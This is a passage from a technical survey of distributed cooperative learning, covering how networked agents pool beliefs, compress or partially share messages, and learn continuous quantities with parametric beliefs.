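Misspecification removes this protection, because one agent's data can count against the group's best hypothesis in every round. In the earlier variant of the two-agent example, hypothesis 1 fits agent 1's data perfectly, but hypothesis 2 is best for the group. Suppose agent 2's sensor doesn't work for the first 200 rounds. With equal influence, the log-odds of hypothesis 2 against hypothesis 1 fall by an average of 0.0625 per round, to −12.5, a belief in hypothesis 2 of about 4 in a million. Once the sensor starts working, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.875 per round, and hypothesis 2 is ahead after about 15 more rounds.

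If the agents had deleted every hypothesis with a belief below 1 in 100,000, hypotheses 2 and 3 would be gone by then. Only hypothesis 1 would be left, with a sum of divergences of 2 instead of 0.25, and more data could not correct this. It is safer for agents to stop sending very low beliefs while still updating them privately, which reduces communication but not computation.

Agents can also delete a hypothesis by accident. An 8-byte number can't represent a positive value much below 10⁻³²³, so the computer rounds smaller beliefs to zero. In the original two-agent example, the belief in hypothesis 1 would reach this limit after about 800 rounds. Agents that store logarithms of beliefs avoid the problem.

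Searching a coarse grid first and refining it only around the best point is another form of early deletion. Suppose sensors at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) measure distances with a noise variance of 1, and the transmitter is at (5, 3). A coarse grid with a spacing of 4 contains (5, 1), (5, 5) and (5, −3), the last of which is the transmitter's mirror image across the line through the first two sensors. The sums of divergences at these points are 2.54, 3.54 and 2, so the mirror image is the best of the three. Refining the grid only around that point would never find the transmitter, although a grid with a spacing of 2 would have included its exact location.

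A designer can give different agents different parts of the list instead of deleting hypotheses for everyone. In *Hypothesis assignment and partial likelihood averaging for cooperative estimation*, Paritosh, Atanasov and Martinez choose the assignment by balancing the quality of the estimate against storage and communication, and design a provably correct algorithm for agents with partial lists. The assignment matters because some hypotheses can be rejected only with a particular agent's data. In the original two-agent example, agent 1 can't distinguish hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 2, so agent 2 has to keep both on its list.

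### Which remedies reduce which costs

Shorter messages reduce traffic but not the number of hypotheses an agent has to process. In *Communication-efficient Distributed Cooperative Learning with Compressed Beliefs*, Toghani and Uribe (2021) cut transmitted bits to 5–10% in simulations, but each agent stores 3m numbers even in the memory-efficient version. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Social Learning in Finite Time* (Sundaram and Mitra, 2020), agents learn the truth in finite time by exchanging one bit per hypothesis. For 10,000 hypotheses that is 1.25 kB instead of 80 kB, but for thirty yes-or-no questions it is still 134 MB. In *Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (2024), agents share their belief in only one randomly chosen hypothesis per round, but they have to keep estimates of their neighbours' other beliefs. None of these methods reduces the data needed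 to distinguish neighbouring grid points.

Parametric beliefs replace the list with a formula. A bell-shaped belief about a position in the plane needs only five numbers: two for its centre and three for its spread. That number doesn't depend on grid spacing, so message size, memory and computation per round no longer grow with precision. Doubling the precision still takes four times as many rounds, but it multiplies total traffic by 4 instead of 16. A joint bell-shaped belief about thirty continuous unknowns needs 495 numbers. The saving depends on the belief having roughly the assumed shape. A belief based on a single distance sensor does not, because it is shaped like a ring.

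Factoring reduces message size and memory use by keeping the number of hypotheses from multiplying when there are several unknowns. Two transmitters on the 100 × 100 grid have 100 million joint positions. If the sensors can tell the two signals apart, the agents can run two separate searches with 20,000 numbers in total. If the sensors measure only the combined strength of both signals, the agents still have to search the joint positions. Factoring also doesn't help with a single transmitter on a very fine grid.

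## Can agents send less than their full beliefs?

Agents can round the numbers they send, leave some of them out or send them less often. Each shortcut changes what the neighbours know, so each needs its own argument that the group still finds the right hypothesis. A shortcut also has to reduce the total amount of data sent, which messages a hundred times shorter don't do if the agents need a hundred times as many rounds.

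### Rounding every belief

Lalitha and colleagues tried rounding the beliefs that sensors send in their simulated target search with 64 hypotheses. After applying Bayes' rule, each sensor multiplies its belief in every hypothesis by a whole number D and sends the nearest whole numbers. The receivers rescale these to sum to 1 and take the geometric average as usual. If D is 4,095, each number fits into 12 bits, so a message takes 96 bytes instead of the 512 it would take at the usual 64 bits per number.

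With 12 bits, the sensors identified the true hypothesis in all 500 runs. Lalitha and colleagues show a run with 8 bits, where D is 255 and a message takes 64 bytes, in which the sensors became certain of a wrong hypothesis. With the same observations and 12 bits, they found the right one.

Any belief below 1/(2D) rounds to zero, and under geometric pooling a zero is permanent and spreads. This is harmless when the hypothesis is wrong, but if a few unlucky early readings push the belief in the right hypothesis below the cut-off, the network ends up rejecting it. If the sensors start with equal beliefs of 1/64, the 8-bit cut-off of 1/510 is only about 8 times lower than the starting belief, while the 12-bit cut-off is about 128 times lower. More bits make this error rarer but don't eliminate it, and Lalitha and colleagues leave open how few bits are enough.

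The answer must depend on the number of hypotheses. On a grid of 10,000 points, each sensor starts with a belief of 0.0001 in each point, which is below the 12-bit cut-off of 0.000122. After the first reading, the sensors would delete every point whose belief had not risen by at least 22%. Sending 1 instead of 0 would keep every point, but the sensors could then never report odds of more than 4,095 to 1.

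In the example with 64 hypotheses, agents can also get down to 96 bytes without rounding. Splitting the belief by axis, as described earlier, leaves 12 numbers of 8 bytes each.

### Sending only the largest changes

Toghani and Uribe compress changes in log-beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. Each agent i keeps its true log-beliefs, log μᵢ, and a public copy, log μ̂ᵢ, which its neighbours also store. In every round, the agent compresses the difference between the two and sends the result to its neighbours. The agent and its neighbours all add this result to the public copy, so their versions stay identical.

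Whatever the compression leaves out remains in the difference, and the agent can send it later. Engineers call this error feedback. Suppose an agent may send one number per round, and its log-beliefs in three hypotheses differ from the public copy by −0.2, −3 and −1. It sends the largest difference, −3, which resets that difference to zero. If its log-beliefs then change by −0.1, −0.5 and −0.4, the differences become −0.3, −0.5 and −1.4, so it sends −1.4 next.

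The agents pool the public copies and then add their new evidence:

log μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(θ) = log μᵢ,ₜ(θ) + γ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [ log μ̂ⱼ(θ) − log μ̂ᵢ(θ) ] + log ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ).

The step size γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far an agent moves its beliefs towards those of its neighbours. With exact copies and γ = 1, the update is the log-linear rule. The agents rescale their beliefs only when they need probabilities.

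Agent i compares its neighbours' copies with its own public copy, not with its true log-beliefs. Because of this and the symmetric weights, agent j loses whatever agent i gains from it in a round. Pooling therefore loses no evidence and never changes the network's total log-odds, however crude the copies are.

This is why compression does not change the long-run rate at which log-beliefs in wrong hypotheses fall. Toghani and Uribe prove this for a suitable γ, even if no hypothesis is exactly true. When the compression involves random choices, the result holds for the average over those choices. Almost any compression method works, as long as its average squared error is at most 1 − ω times the squared size of the original, for some ω above zero. Sending only the k largest of m changes satisfies this with ω = k/m.

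Compression lengthens the start-up period in the finite-time guarantee. The waiting time N(ρ) stays the same, but the start-up constant γ₁ grows like √(nm)/(δ⁴ω²), where δ is the spectral gap. For three sensors in a line, 400 hypotheses and ω = 0.05, γ₁ is about 130 billion, compared with 182 for the uncompressed rule. The theorem also sets γ to about 0.0002 in this case, so the sensors would hardly pool at all. Toghani and Uribe believe the bound is loose. As it stands, the bound has no practical value, and the case for the method rests on their experiments.

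They simulated 100 agents and 400 hypotheses on several networks, with random models and data that no hypothesis matched exactly. An agent that sends selected changes needs 64 bits for each value and 9 bits for its position in the list, which gives these message sizes:

| What an agent sends | Bytes per message | Share of a full message |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 numbers | 3,200 | 100% |
| The 20 largest changes | 183 | 5.7% |
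| All 400 changes, at 2 bits each | 108 | 3.4% |
| The 4 largest changes | 37 | 1.1% |

Toghani and Uribe measured total traffic until the agents reached a given accuracy. On a grid with opposite edges joined, agents sending compressed messages used about 5–20% of the traffic that full messages required, but took more rounds. Sending the largest tenth of the changes took about as many rounds as sending full messages, with about a tenth of the traffic. Sending only the largest change reduced total traffic to 2.5% of the full amount. Since each message was then about 1/350 the length of a full one, the agents must have needed about nine times as many rounds.

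Choosing the entries at random worked less well than choosing the largest. The results also depend on a well-chosen γ, which Toghani and Uribe found by trying several values in each setting. A designer who can't run such trials in advance may save less communication.

### Sharing a single hypothesis

Sometimes only one hypothesis matters. For example, a network of weather stations may need to determine only whether it is sunny, without distinguishing rain from snow. In *Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing*, Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020) have the agents share only their belief in this one hypothesis, so each message contains one number.

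The receiver has to fill in the missing probabilities before it can pool the beliefs. In the simplest scheme, it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other hypotheses. If there are five hypotheses and a neighbour reports 0.4 for the shared one, the receiver assigns 0.15 to each of the other four. It does the same to its own belief, so in every round it loses the information about which of the other hypotheses were more probable.

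The agents then in effect compare the shared hypothesis with a composite of all the others, which gives each observation the average of its probabilities under those hypotheses. If the shared hypothesis is false, the composite usually doesn't match the data either, so the problem is misspecified, and the agents settle on whichever of the two has the smaller influence-weighted sum of divergences.

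That can be the false one. Suppose every agent's readings are normally distributed with variance 1, and three hypotheses predict means of 0, 0.5 and 5. The true mean is 0. The outcome depends on which hypothesis the agents share:

| Mean under shared hypothesis | Its divergence | Divergence of the composite | What the agents conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | True, correctly |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.68 | True, wrongly |
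| 5 | 12.5 | 0.03 | False, correctly |

In the second row, the composite contains the truth but gives half its weight to a mean of 5, which the readings practically exclude. A false hypothesis close to the truth fits the readings better than this mixture, so the agents become more certain of it as they get more data.

In another scheme, an agent combines its own full belief with its neighbours' partial ones, filling in only what the neighbours left out. Bordignon and colleagues simulated ten agents, none of which could identify the truth alone, with these three distributions. With self-weights of 0.5, both schemes failed when the agents shared the hypothesis with mean 0.5. With self-weights of 0.9, agents that used their own full beliefs reached the right conclusion whichever hypothesis they shared. They retained more of their own evidence against a mean of 5. For a range of problems, the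 theory for this scheme predicts neither success nor failure.

In *Memory-Aware Social Learning under Partial Information Sharing* (Cirillo, Bordignon and colleagues, 2023), receivers split the probability that a neighbour leaves unreported in proportion to their own current beliefs. If an agent believes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and a neighbour reports 0.5 for the first hypothesis, the agent divides the other 0.5 in the ratio 3 to 1 and assumes that the neighbour believes (0.5, 0.375, 0.125).

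Filling in this way removes the error in the table. If the problem is globally identifiable, every agent's belief in a false shared hypothesis goes to zero. The proof also requires the mild condition that no agent's model of the truth is an exact weighted average of its models of hypotheses it can distinguish from the truth.

When the shared hypothesis is true, the agents' belief in it settles at 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ = Πᵢ ρᵢ^πᵢ. If all initial beliefs are equal, ρᵢ is the number of wrong hypotheses that agent i can't distinguish from the truth. If at least one agent could identify the truth on its own, ρ is zero and every agent's belief goes to 1. Otherwise the agents never become certain.

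An agent may even believe a wrong hypothesis more strongly than the truth. Suppose there are six hypotheses and two agents with equal influence. Agent 1 can't distinguish the truth from one wrong hypothesis, and agent 2 can't distinguish it from the other four. Then ρ = √(1 × 4) = 2, and both agents end up with belief 1/3 in the truth. Agent 2 spreads the remaining 2/3 over four hypotheses, but agent 1 puts all of it on one. Agent 1 would therefore be wrong if it picked the hypothesis it believes most, even though its data rule out more wrong hypotheses than agent 2's.

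Cirillo and colleagues therefore replace the usual decision rule with a threshold. With equal initial beliefs, an agent accepts the shared hypothesis if its belief stays above a value just below 1/m (1/6 in this example). This works because belief in a false shared hypothesis goes to zero. A designer can program sensors to decide this way, but a person would probably read a belief of 1/3 as a reason to doubt.

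### Taking the hypotheses in turn

To find the best of m hypotheses, the agents have to vary which one they share their beliefs about. In *Social Opinion Formation and Decision Making Under Communication Trends* (Kayaalp, Bordignon and Sayed, 2022), all agents share their beliefs about the same randomly chosen hypothesis in each round, like people discussing a trending topic. Receivers again use their own beliefs to fill in what wasn't sent. Devices that start from the same random key can pick the same hypothesis every time without a central controller.

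*Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* combines this idea with the minimum rule. Each agent stores an estimate of every neighbour's full belief. When a neighbour reports its belief in the hypothesis chosen for that round, the agent updates that entry in its estimate and rescales the estimate to sum to 1. The agent then takes the lowest value for each hypothesis as usual, using these estimates in place of its neighbours' actual beliefs.

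The main theorem gives the same lower bound on the long-run rate as for full sharing. It requires that one hypothesis is true for every agent, that the network is strongly connected, and that for each pair of hypotheses, at least one agent can tell them apart. Every hypothesis must also have a positive chance of being the one shared in every round; agents that always share the same hypothesis don't learn.

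The proof is incomplete because it requires the stored estimates of the belief in the truth to stay above some positive number, but doesn't show that they do. When a neighbour reports a higher belief in another hypothesis than before, rescaling lowers the estimate for the truth, and the proof doesn't rule out that these reductions accumulate. In a simulation with 100 agents and 20 hypotheses, the agents learned the truth, though more slowly than with full sharing. A variant that saves memory by using an agent's own beliefs in place of missing values was slower still.

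Delays can be long even when the long-run rate is unchanged. A fixed cycle through 10,000 grid points takes 10,000 rounds, or almost three hours at one round per second. In that time, each agent sends each neighbour 10,000 numbers, as many as one full belief contains. If the agents choose points at random, covering every point takes about 98,000 rounds on average. Information about a point is also delayed at every link it crosses until that point's turn comes.

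Total traffic can still fall. In the earlier example with a spacing of one metre, sensors that shared full beliefs needed about 50 rounds and sent 500,000 numbers per link in each direction. If a single cycle were enough for sensors that share one point at a time, they would send 10,000 numbers, but they would need 200 times as many rounds of observations.

Sensors would send just as little if they collected data silently for 10,000 rounds and then exchanged full beliefs once. So the traffic falls because the agents gather more data for each number they send. Splitting up the belief only spreads the message out over time, which helps if a radio can't handle long messages. To reduce traffic without waiting so long, agents have to be selective about what they send, as in Toghani and Uribe's scheme, where messages 350 times shorter required only about nine times as many rounds.

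### Longer gaps between messages

Agents can also send their full beliefs less and less often. In *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks*, agents update their private beliefs every round but exchange shared beliefs only after gaps of a, a², a³ rounds and so on. With a = 3, they communicate six times in the first 1,000 rounds, in rounds 1, 4, 13, 40, 121 and 364. They update their shared beliefs with the minimum rule at each exchange and leave them unchanged in between.

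All agents still learn the truth, and their beliefs in wrong hypotheses still fall exponentially, however large a is. But the guaranteed rate for agent i is only

max over j of dⱼ(θ)/a^(h+1),

where h is the number of links from agent j to agent i. Just before an exchange, the informed agent's own shared belief rests on data from only the first 1/a of the elapsed time, which explains one factor of a. Each link then adds another, because a neighbour has to wait until the next exchange to pass the news on.

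Suppose one agent has a divergence of 0.511 and no other agent has useful data. If agents communicate in every round, a belief falling at this rate shrinks by a factor of 100 in 9 rounds. With a = 3, the guaranteed rates imply that the same reduction would take 27 rounds for the informed agent's shared belief, 81 for an agent one link away and 243 for an agent two links away.

Whether the growing gaps are worthwhile depends on how certain the agents need to be. With these gaps, agents communicate 5 times in 243 rounds. Agents that communicate in every round need about 11 rounds to achieve the same result for the agent two links away, including the time information takes to travel. The growing gaps therefore save about half the messages but take more than 20 times as long. For a reduction by a factor of 10¹², agents using the growing gaps need 7 exchanges instead of about 56, but they take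 1,460 rounds.

The growing gaps also change where a designer should put the best-informed agent. If that agent's data are much stronger than everyone else's, the slowest agent learns fastest when the best-informed agent is as close as possible to the agent farthest from it. The best-informed agent's influence, which determines the rate under the log-linear rule, no longer matters.

The argument for sending fewer messages rather than shorter ones is that the delay in getting a short message through exceeds the time needed to transmit its contents. That makes sense for a belief over ten hypotheses, but message size matters too when there are 10,000.

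On a fixed timetable, agents send their beliefs whether or not they have anything new to report. *Distributed Inference with Sparse and Quantized Communication* (Mitra, Richards and colleagues, 2020) uses event-triggered sending instead. At certain rounds, an agent compares its current belief in each hypothesis with the one it last sent to a given neighbour, and it sends an update only if a trigger condition holds. This suits the minimum rule, because sending a belief that hasn't fallen would rarely change the neighbour's belief.

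The agents then mostly send information away from its source. Mitra and colleagues give an example of three agents in a path, where all upstream messages eventually stop with probability 1. The triggers therefore reduce traffic most where few agents have informative data. Each agent needs more memory, because it has to store what it last sent to each neighbour about each hypothesis.

### Sending a random hypothesis

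In social sampling, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and sends only the name of that hypothesis. An agent with a belief of 0.7 in A names A 70% of the time. With 10,000 hypotheses, a name takes 14 bits. The receiver can treat the message as a belief of 1 in the named hypothesis and 0 in the others, and include it in a linear pool, because these messages equal the sender's beliefs on average. Geometric pooling would not work, because it multiplies beliefs, so each zero in the message would make the pooled belief in that hypothesis zero.

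Sampling adds considerable noise. If agents with no new data keep sampling and averaging with fixed weights, chance eventually makes all of them certain of one hypothesis. If they all start with a belief of 0.7 in A, they settle on A in 70% of runs. New observations pull them back towards the truth, but small beliefs remain hard to communicate. A hypothesis with a belief of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 messages, so a receiver needs many messages to distinguish it from one with a belief of 0.0001, and that difference matters a great deal under the log-linear rule. Toghani and Uribe suggest combining social sampling with their compression scheme as future work.

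### Seeing only what others choose

People often see what others do without learning how confident they are. A farmer, for example, sees which seed the neighbours plant. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, studies agents who get a private signal in every round, see their neighbours' choices from the previous round and then make their own. Each state of the world has exactly one correct choice, which is different for each state. An agent's learning rate is its error exponent.

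Brandl proves that when agents see only each other's choices, the learning rate of the slowest agent cannot exceed a fixed limit, regardless of the number of agents, the network and the strategies they use. The limit depends only on how informative each agent's own signals are. If agents instead share full beliefs, have equal influence and receive equally good, independent data, the error exponent grows in proportion to the number of agents. A large group that sees only choices therefore leaves almost all its private information unused.

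Choosing well conflicts with informing others. Suppose the state is either A or B, and an agent sees all its neighbours choosing A. To make mistakes very rare when A is true, the agent must also choose A, even if its own signals favour B. But if every agent is this reluctant to deviate, then when B is true, misleading early signals may lead everyone to choose A forever. To prevent this, agents must sometimes follow their own signals against the majority, and they will sometimes be wrong when they do.

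The theorem does not limit every agent's learning rate. One agent could learn faster if the others used their choices purely to reveal their signals, but those others would then often choose wrongly. Brandl extends the limit to every agent in a strongly connected network when the agents are rational and discount future rewards. In equilibrium they all learn at the same rate, because an agent that learned more slowly than a neighbour could copy that neighbour.

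The theorem also concerns only the speed of learning. It assumes that every agent's signals help to distinguish every pair of states, so each agent could find the truth alone, and that no single signal is arbitrarily strong. If the agents' signals are independent and identically distributed, a large enough group can come arbitrarily close to the limit. When everyone sees everyone, the group can do this if each agent follows its own past signals when they strongly favour one state, and otherwise copies the most popular choice of the previous round.

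The limit is higher if rational agents see their neighbours' signals as well as their choices. If all signals are independent, the limit then depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, not on the size of the network.

These agents are limited by having to communicate through their choices, not by the shortness of their messages. Brandl allows infinitely many choices, enough to encode any signal, but only one of them is correct, so an agent that encodes its signal in its choice usually has to choose wrongly. Sensors can avoid this conflict by sending messages separate from their decisions. If sensors that read only "near" or "far" broadcast each reading to all the others as a single bit, and knew one another's likelihood models, each would have the whole group's data one round later. Their error exponent would again grow with the number of sensors.

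## Can agents learn a continuous quantity without listing every hypothesis?

A transmitter can be anywhere in a field, so a grid of possible positions only approximates its location, and the number of grid points needed rises steeply with precision. Agents can avoid the grid by describing a belief with a few numbers, such as the centre and width of a bell curve. The log-linear rule suits this approach because, for many common kinds of data, combining curves from one family produces another curve in the same family. However, the convergence proof must establish a different result from the one used for a finite list of hypotheses.

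### What convergence means on a continuum

The proof for a finite list relied on a gap between the best hypothesis and the next best. A continuum has no such gap, because for any wrong position, another wrong position lies closer to the transmitter and fits almost as well as the true one. The smallest rejection rate is therefore zero, and the earlier finite-time guarantee never takes effect.

A belief over a continuum is a density, which gives probability to regions rather than single points, so even the true position has probability zero. Convergence therefore has to mean that the belief in any region around the best hypothesis, however small, approaches 1.

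For a region B, the log-linear rule becomes

μᵢ,ₜ₊₁(B) ∝ ∫_B ℓᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁|θ) Πⱼ μⱼ,ₜ(θ)^aᵢⱼ dθ,

where μⱼ,ₜ(θ) is now agent j's density at θ. Nedić and colleagues obtain it from the same optimisation problem as before, with integrals in place of sums. Because the weights sum to 1, the result doesn't depend on whether the agents measure positions in metres or in feet.

The size of a region should reflect how differently its hypotheses predict the data. Nedić and colleagues use the Hellinger distance h, which for two distributions p and q is given by

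h²(p, q) = ½ Σₛ ( √p(s) − √q(s) )².

The Hellinger distance h between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both. A ball of radius r around θ* contains every hypothesis for which h², averaged over the agents, is at most r². For a fair coin, the hypotheses that put the probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.55 form a ball with a radius of about 0.035. Unlike KL divergence, the Hellinger distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if two hypotheses are close together and one is far from θ*, the other is too. The proof can therefore treat a small cluster of hypotheses together.

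### Covering the space with balls

The simplest infinite case is an endless list of hypotheses. Suppose the possible probabilities of heads are 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/k for k = 3, 4, 5, .... Infinitely many hypotheses cluster near 1/2, but only finitely many lie outside any ball around 1/2. Nedić and colleagues prove that, in such cases, the belief outside a ball of radius r eventually falls at least as fast as a constant times exp(−tr²), where t is the number of steps. The proof applies a union bound to the hypotheses outside the ball.

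An earlier version of the theorem, in *Distributed Learning with Infinitely Many Hypotheses* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2016), also covers only finitely many hypotheses. Its conditions appear to allow infinitely many outside the ball, if they become sparse enough at large divergences. But the theorem also assumes that every model gives every possible observation a probability above α, so no divergence can exceed log(1/α), and infinitely many hypotheses below that limit would violate the sparsity condition.

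For a closed, bounded region of d-dimensional space, a union bound over single hypotheses would have infinitely many terms. The 2017 proof by Nedić and colleagues therefore groups them:

- It divides everything outside the ball into rings around θ*, and covers each ring with small balls whose radius is half the ring's inner radius.
- It compares the total likelihood of each small ball with that of a tiny ball around θ*. The chance that the data favour the wrong ball should fall exponentially.
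- It adds up these chances over the small balls, of which there are finitely many.
- It requires the initial belief near θ* not to be too thin. A uniform belief gives a ball of radius 1/√t a probability of roughly t^(−d/2), which shrinks far more slowly than an exponential.

With high probability, the belief outside the ball is at most a constant times exp(−tr²/32) after a start-up period. (The printed theorem has 16 in place of 32, but the proof gives 32.) The bound applies when one hypothesis is true for every agent, all agents start with the same belief, and the weights are doubly stochastic.

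The rings keep the effect of the dimension d small. The balls are larger further out, so each ring needs about the same number of balls. That number grows exponentially with d, but the waiting time depends on its logarithm and so grows in proportion to d/r². The radius of the ball in which agents can be confident therefore shrinks only like 1/√t, even though the belief outside any fixed ball falls exponentially.

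The constants are very conservative, as they are in the finite-set bounds. For a single agent tossing a fair coin, the guarantee for the range 0.45 to 0.55 for the probability of heads applies only after well over 100,000 tosses, although nearly all of the agent's belief is usually in that range after 1,000.

The proof also has a gap when there are several agents. Its second step assumes that likelihoods raised to fractional powers still add up to at most 1 over all possible observations. For a fair coin, the square roots of the two probabilities add up to about 1.41, and the excess compounds in every round. A later manuscript, *Non-asymptotic Concentration Rates in Cooperative Learning Part II* by Uribe, Olshevsky and Nedić, avoids this step by comparing each ball with a single hypothesis near θ*, but it leaves out the initial belief in the region around that hypothesis, which the argument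 needs.

The conclusion holds in the long run, and a shorter argument supports it. When agents have equal influence, the log-linear rule in effect raises each likelihood to the power 1/n. With two or more agents, the likelihood ratio of a hypothesis outside the ball to θ*, raised to this power, is multiplied on average by at most exp(−2r²) each round. This bound holds for every hypothesis outside the ball, so their combined weight shrinks at least this fast, and there is no need to count balls. The weight near θ* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The argument fails for a single Bayesian agent, because the average of an ordinary likelihood ratio stays at 1.

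### Beliefs described by a few numbers

The theorems say that densities concentrate, but not how an agent can store or send one. For a coin's probability of heads θ, a convenient belief is the beta distribution, which is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1−θ)^(β−1). The numbers α and β work like counts of heads and tails. Seeing heads multiplies the belief by θ, which adds 1 to α. Geometric pooling multiplies powers of θ and of 1 − θ, so it averages the exponents. The whole update is

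αᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ αⱼ,ₜ + x and βᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ βⱼ,ₜ + 1 − x,

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each message contains two numbers, and no agent ever lists the possible values of θ.

Nedić and colleagues give an example with four agents in a ring, whose coins land heads with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each agent gives itself a weight of 2/3 and each neighbour 1/6. No single θ matches all four coins, and the best compromise is 0.5. On its own, agent 1 would become certain that θ is 0.2. After 100 rounds of this update, starting from a uniform belief, its estimate is on average 0.007 below 0.5.

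The same method works for any exponential family, meaning likelihoods of the form

ℓ(s|θ) = H(s) exp( M(θ)·T(s) − C(θ) ).

T(s) contains everything in the observation that matters for θ. The matching belief, called a conjugate prior, is proportional to exp( M(θ)·χ − νC(θ) ). Its logarithm is linear in χ and ν, up to a constant, so averaging log-beliefs just averages χ and ν. An observation then adds T(s) to χ and 1 to ν:

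χᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ χⱼ,ₜ + T(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) and νᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ νⱼ,ₜ + 1.

This covers many standard problems:

| Data | Unknown | Belief | Numbers per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Probability of heads | Beta | 2 |
| Counts of random events (Poisson) | Average count | Gamma | 2 |
| Readings with normal noise of known variance | Mean | Normal | 2 |
| Readings with normal noise | Mean and variance | Normal-gamma | 4 |

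The linear rule doesn't keep an agent's belief a single bell curve. The arithmetic average of two bell curves is a mixture, with two peaks if they are far apart, and the number of curves in the mixture grows as agents keep pooling.

### The Gaussian case

Normal (Gaussian) beliefs are easiest to work with in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Pooling averages the precisions, and the new mean is an average of the old means weighted by aᵢⱼ times precision. Suppose two agents have means of 0 and 3 and precisions of 1 and 2, and the first agent gives both beliefs equal weight. The pooled precision is 1.5 and the pooled mean is (0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 × 3)/1.5 = 2, closer to the more precise belief. If the agent then observes 5 with a precision of 0.5, its precision rises to 2 and its mean moves to (1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5)/2 = 2.75.

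If the two original beliefs came from independent data, their combined precision should have been 3, not 1.5. The agents are underconfident for the same reason as on a finite list. After 100 rounds with 20 agents and readings of precision 1, each agent's belief has a standard deviation of about 0.1, but its mean is typically off by about 0.02. Agents can correct this by multiplying the precision by n, the number of agents, when reading off the belief. *Decentralized Online Ensembles of Gaussian Processes for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses this correction for agents that learn an unknown function together. The agents average the matrices and vectors that summarise their new evidence over several exchanges, then multiply by n to estimate the total.

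In two dimensions, the precision becomes a 2 × 2 matrix, and storing a belief takes five numbers (40 bytes), compared with 80 kB for a 100 × 100 grid.

Uribe and colleagues simulated these updates for six estimation problems on five kinds of network with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, for up to 100,000 rounds. Agents came close to the optimum faster in fully linked and random networks. The star network was the worst in most cases, which surprised the researchers. They suggest the central agent can't exploit its position because it doesn't know it is central.

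The weights probably explain more. With lazy Metropolis weights, an outer agent in a star of 1,000 agents gives the centre a weight of only 1/2,000, so it relies almost entirely on its own data for the first few hundred rounds. An agent on a path quickly pools data with its nearest neighbours, even though information takes far longer to cross the whole network. The spectral gap measures only how fast information spreads across the whole network, so it doesn't predict which network does better early on.

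### Two agents that each see half the problem

Lalitha, Kilinc and colleagues (2019), in *Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning on Graphs*, use Gaussian beliefs to train a model that neither of two agents could learn alone. The task is to predict a number y from two inputs:

y = −0.3 + 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ + noise.

The agents have to find the three coefficients. In agent 1's data, x₂ is always 0 and x₁ varies between −1 and 1. In agent 2's data, x₁ is always 0 and x₂ varies between −1.5 and 1.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. Both agents start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5 for each coefficient. Agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.1, and agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.6.

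The researchers then tested predictions on data in which both inputs vary. Both agents predicted as accurately as a central learner with access to both inputs when they communicated, but had larger errors than it when they did not.

The design lets us estimate roughly how much error each agent would add by learning alone. Even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 0.64 from the noise. Agent 1 alone never learns the coefficient of x₂ and keeps its initial guess of 0, which adds about 0.48 to the error if the test inputs cover the same ranges. Agent 2 alone adds about 0.08.

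The weights give agent 1 an influence of 6/7 and agent 2 only 1/7. The agents can still learn, because the same set of coefficients is true for both. But confidence in the coefficient of x₂ grows at a seventh of the rate it would if agent 2 kept its evidence at full weight.

The theorem in the same paper covers only a finite list of M models, and the sample size it requires grows with log M. To apply it to a continuum, Lalitha and colleagues choose M points so that every model is within an average KL divergence of r from one of them. The extra prediction error is then at most proportional to √r. This approach also requires one point on the list to be the best for every agent, which is often not the case when the true model lies between points. The researchers acknowledge that their regression experiment has neither the finite list nor the bounded likelihoods that the theorem assumes, so the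 experiment extends the theory instead of testing it.

### Beliefs with awkward shapes

Only certain likelihoods have conjugate beliefs, and the ring-shaped likelihoods of distance sensors are not among them. A single bell curve also can't describe a belief with two peaks, such as one split between the transmitter's position and its mirror image. For other models, the agent may be unable to compute the integral that rescales its belief.

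One remedy is variational inference, in which the agent picks the best approximation from a convenient family. The log-linear belief p minimises the function G described earlier. If the agent minimises G over bell curves only, it gets the bell curve q with the smallest KL divergence D(q‖p) from p. *Decentralized Bayesian Learning over Graphs* (2019) applies the approximation at the Bayesian update, and the agents then average their log-beliefs as usual. Pooling bell curves this way gives another bell curve, so this step adds no further error.

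Approximating beliefs before pooling them can still cause serious errors. Suppose two agents both believe that a target is equally likely to be near −3 or near 3. If they pool their full beliefs, both peaks remain. But D(q‖p) heavily penalises probability in the empty region between the peaks, so the best narrow bell curve covers only one of them. If agent 1 settles on −3 and agent 2 on 3, with equal precisions, pooling gives a bell curve centred on 0, where neither agent expected the target to be.

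Campbell and How (2014), in *Approximate Decentralized Bayesian Inference*, identify this as a general problem with combining approximate beliefs. Many models have symmetries, and approximation breaks them differently at each agent. For example, two agents may both find clusters of data at 0 and 10, but agent 1 may label them A and B while agent 2 labels them B and A. Averaging label by label puts both clusters at 5. To account for the broken symmetries, they add an optimisation step when combining beliefs. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method improved on earlier ones in both computation and prediction quality.

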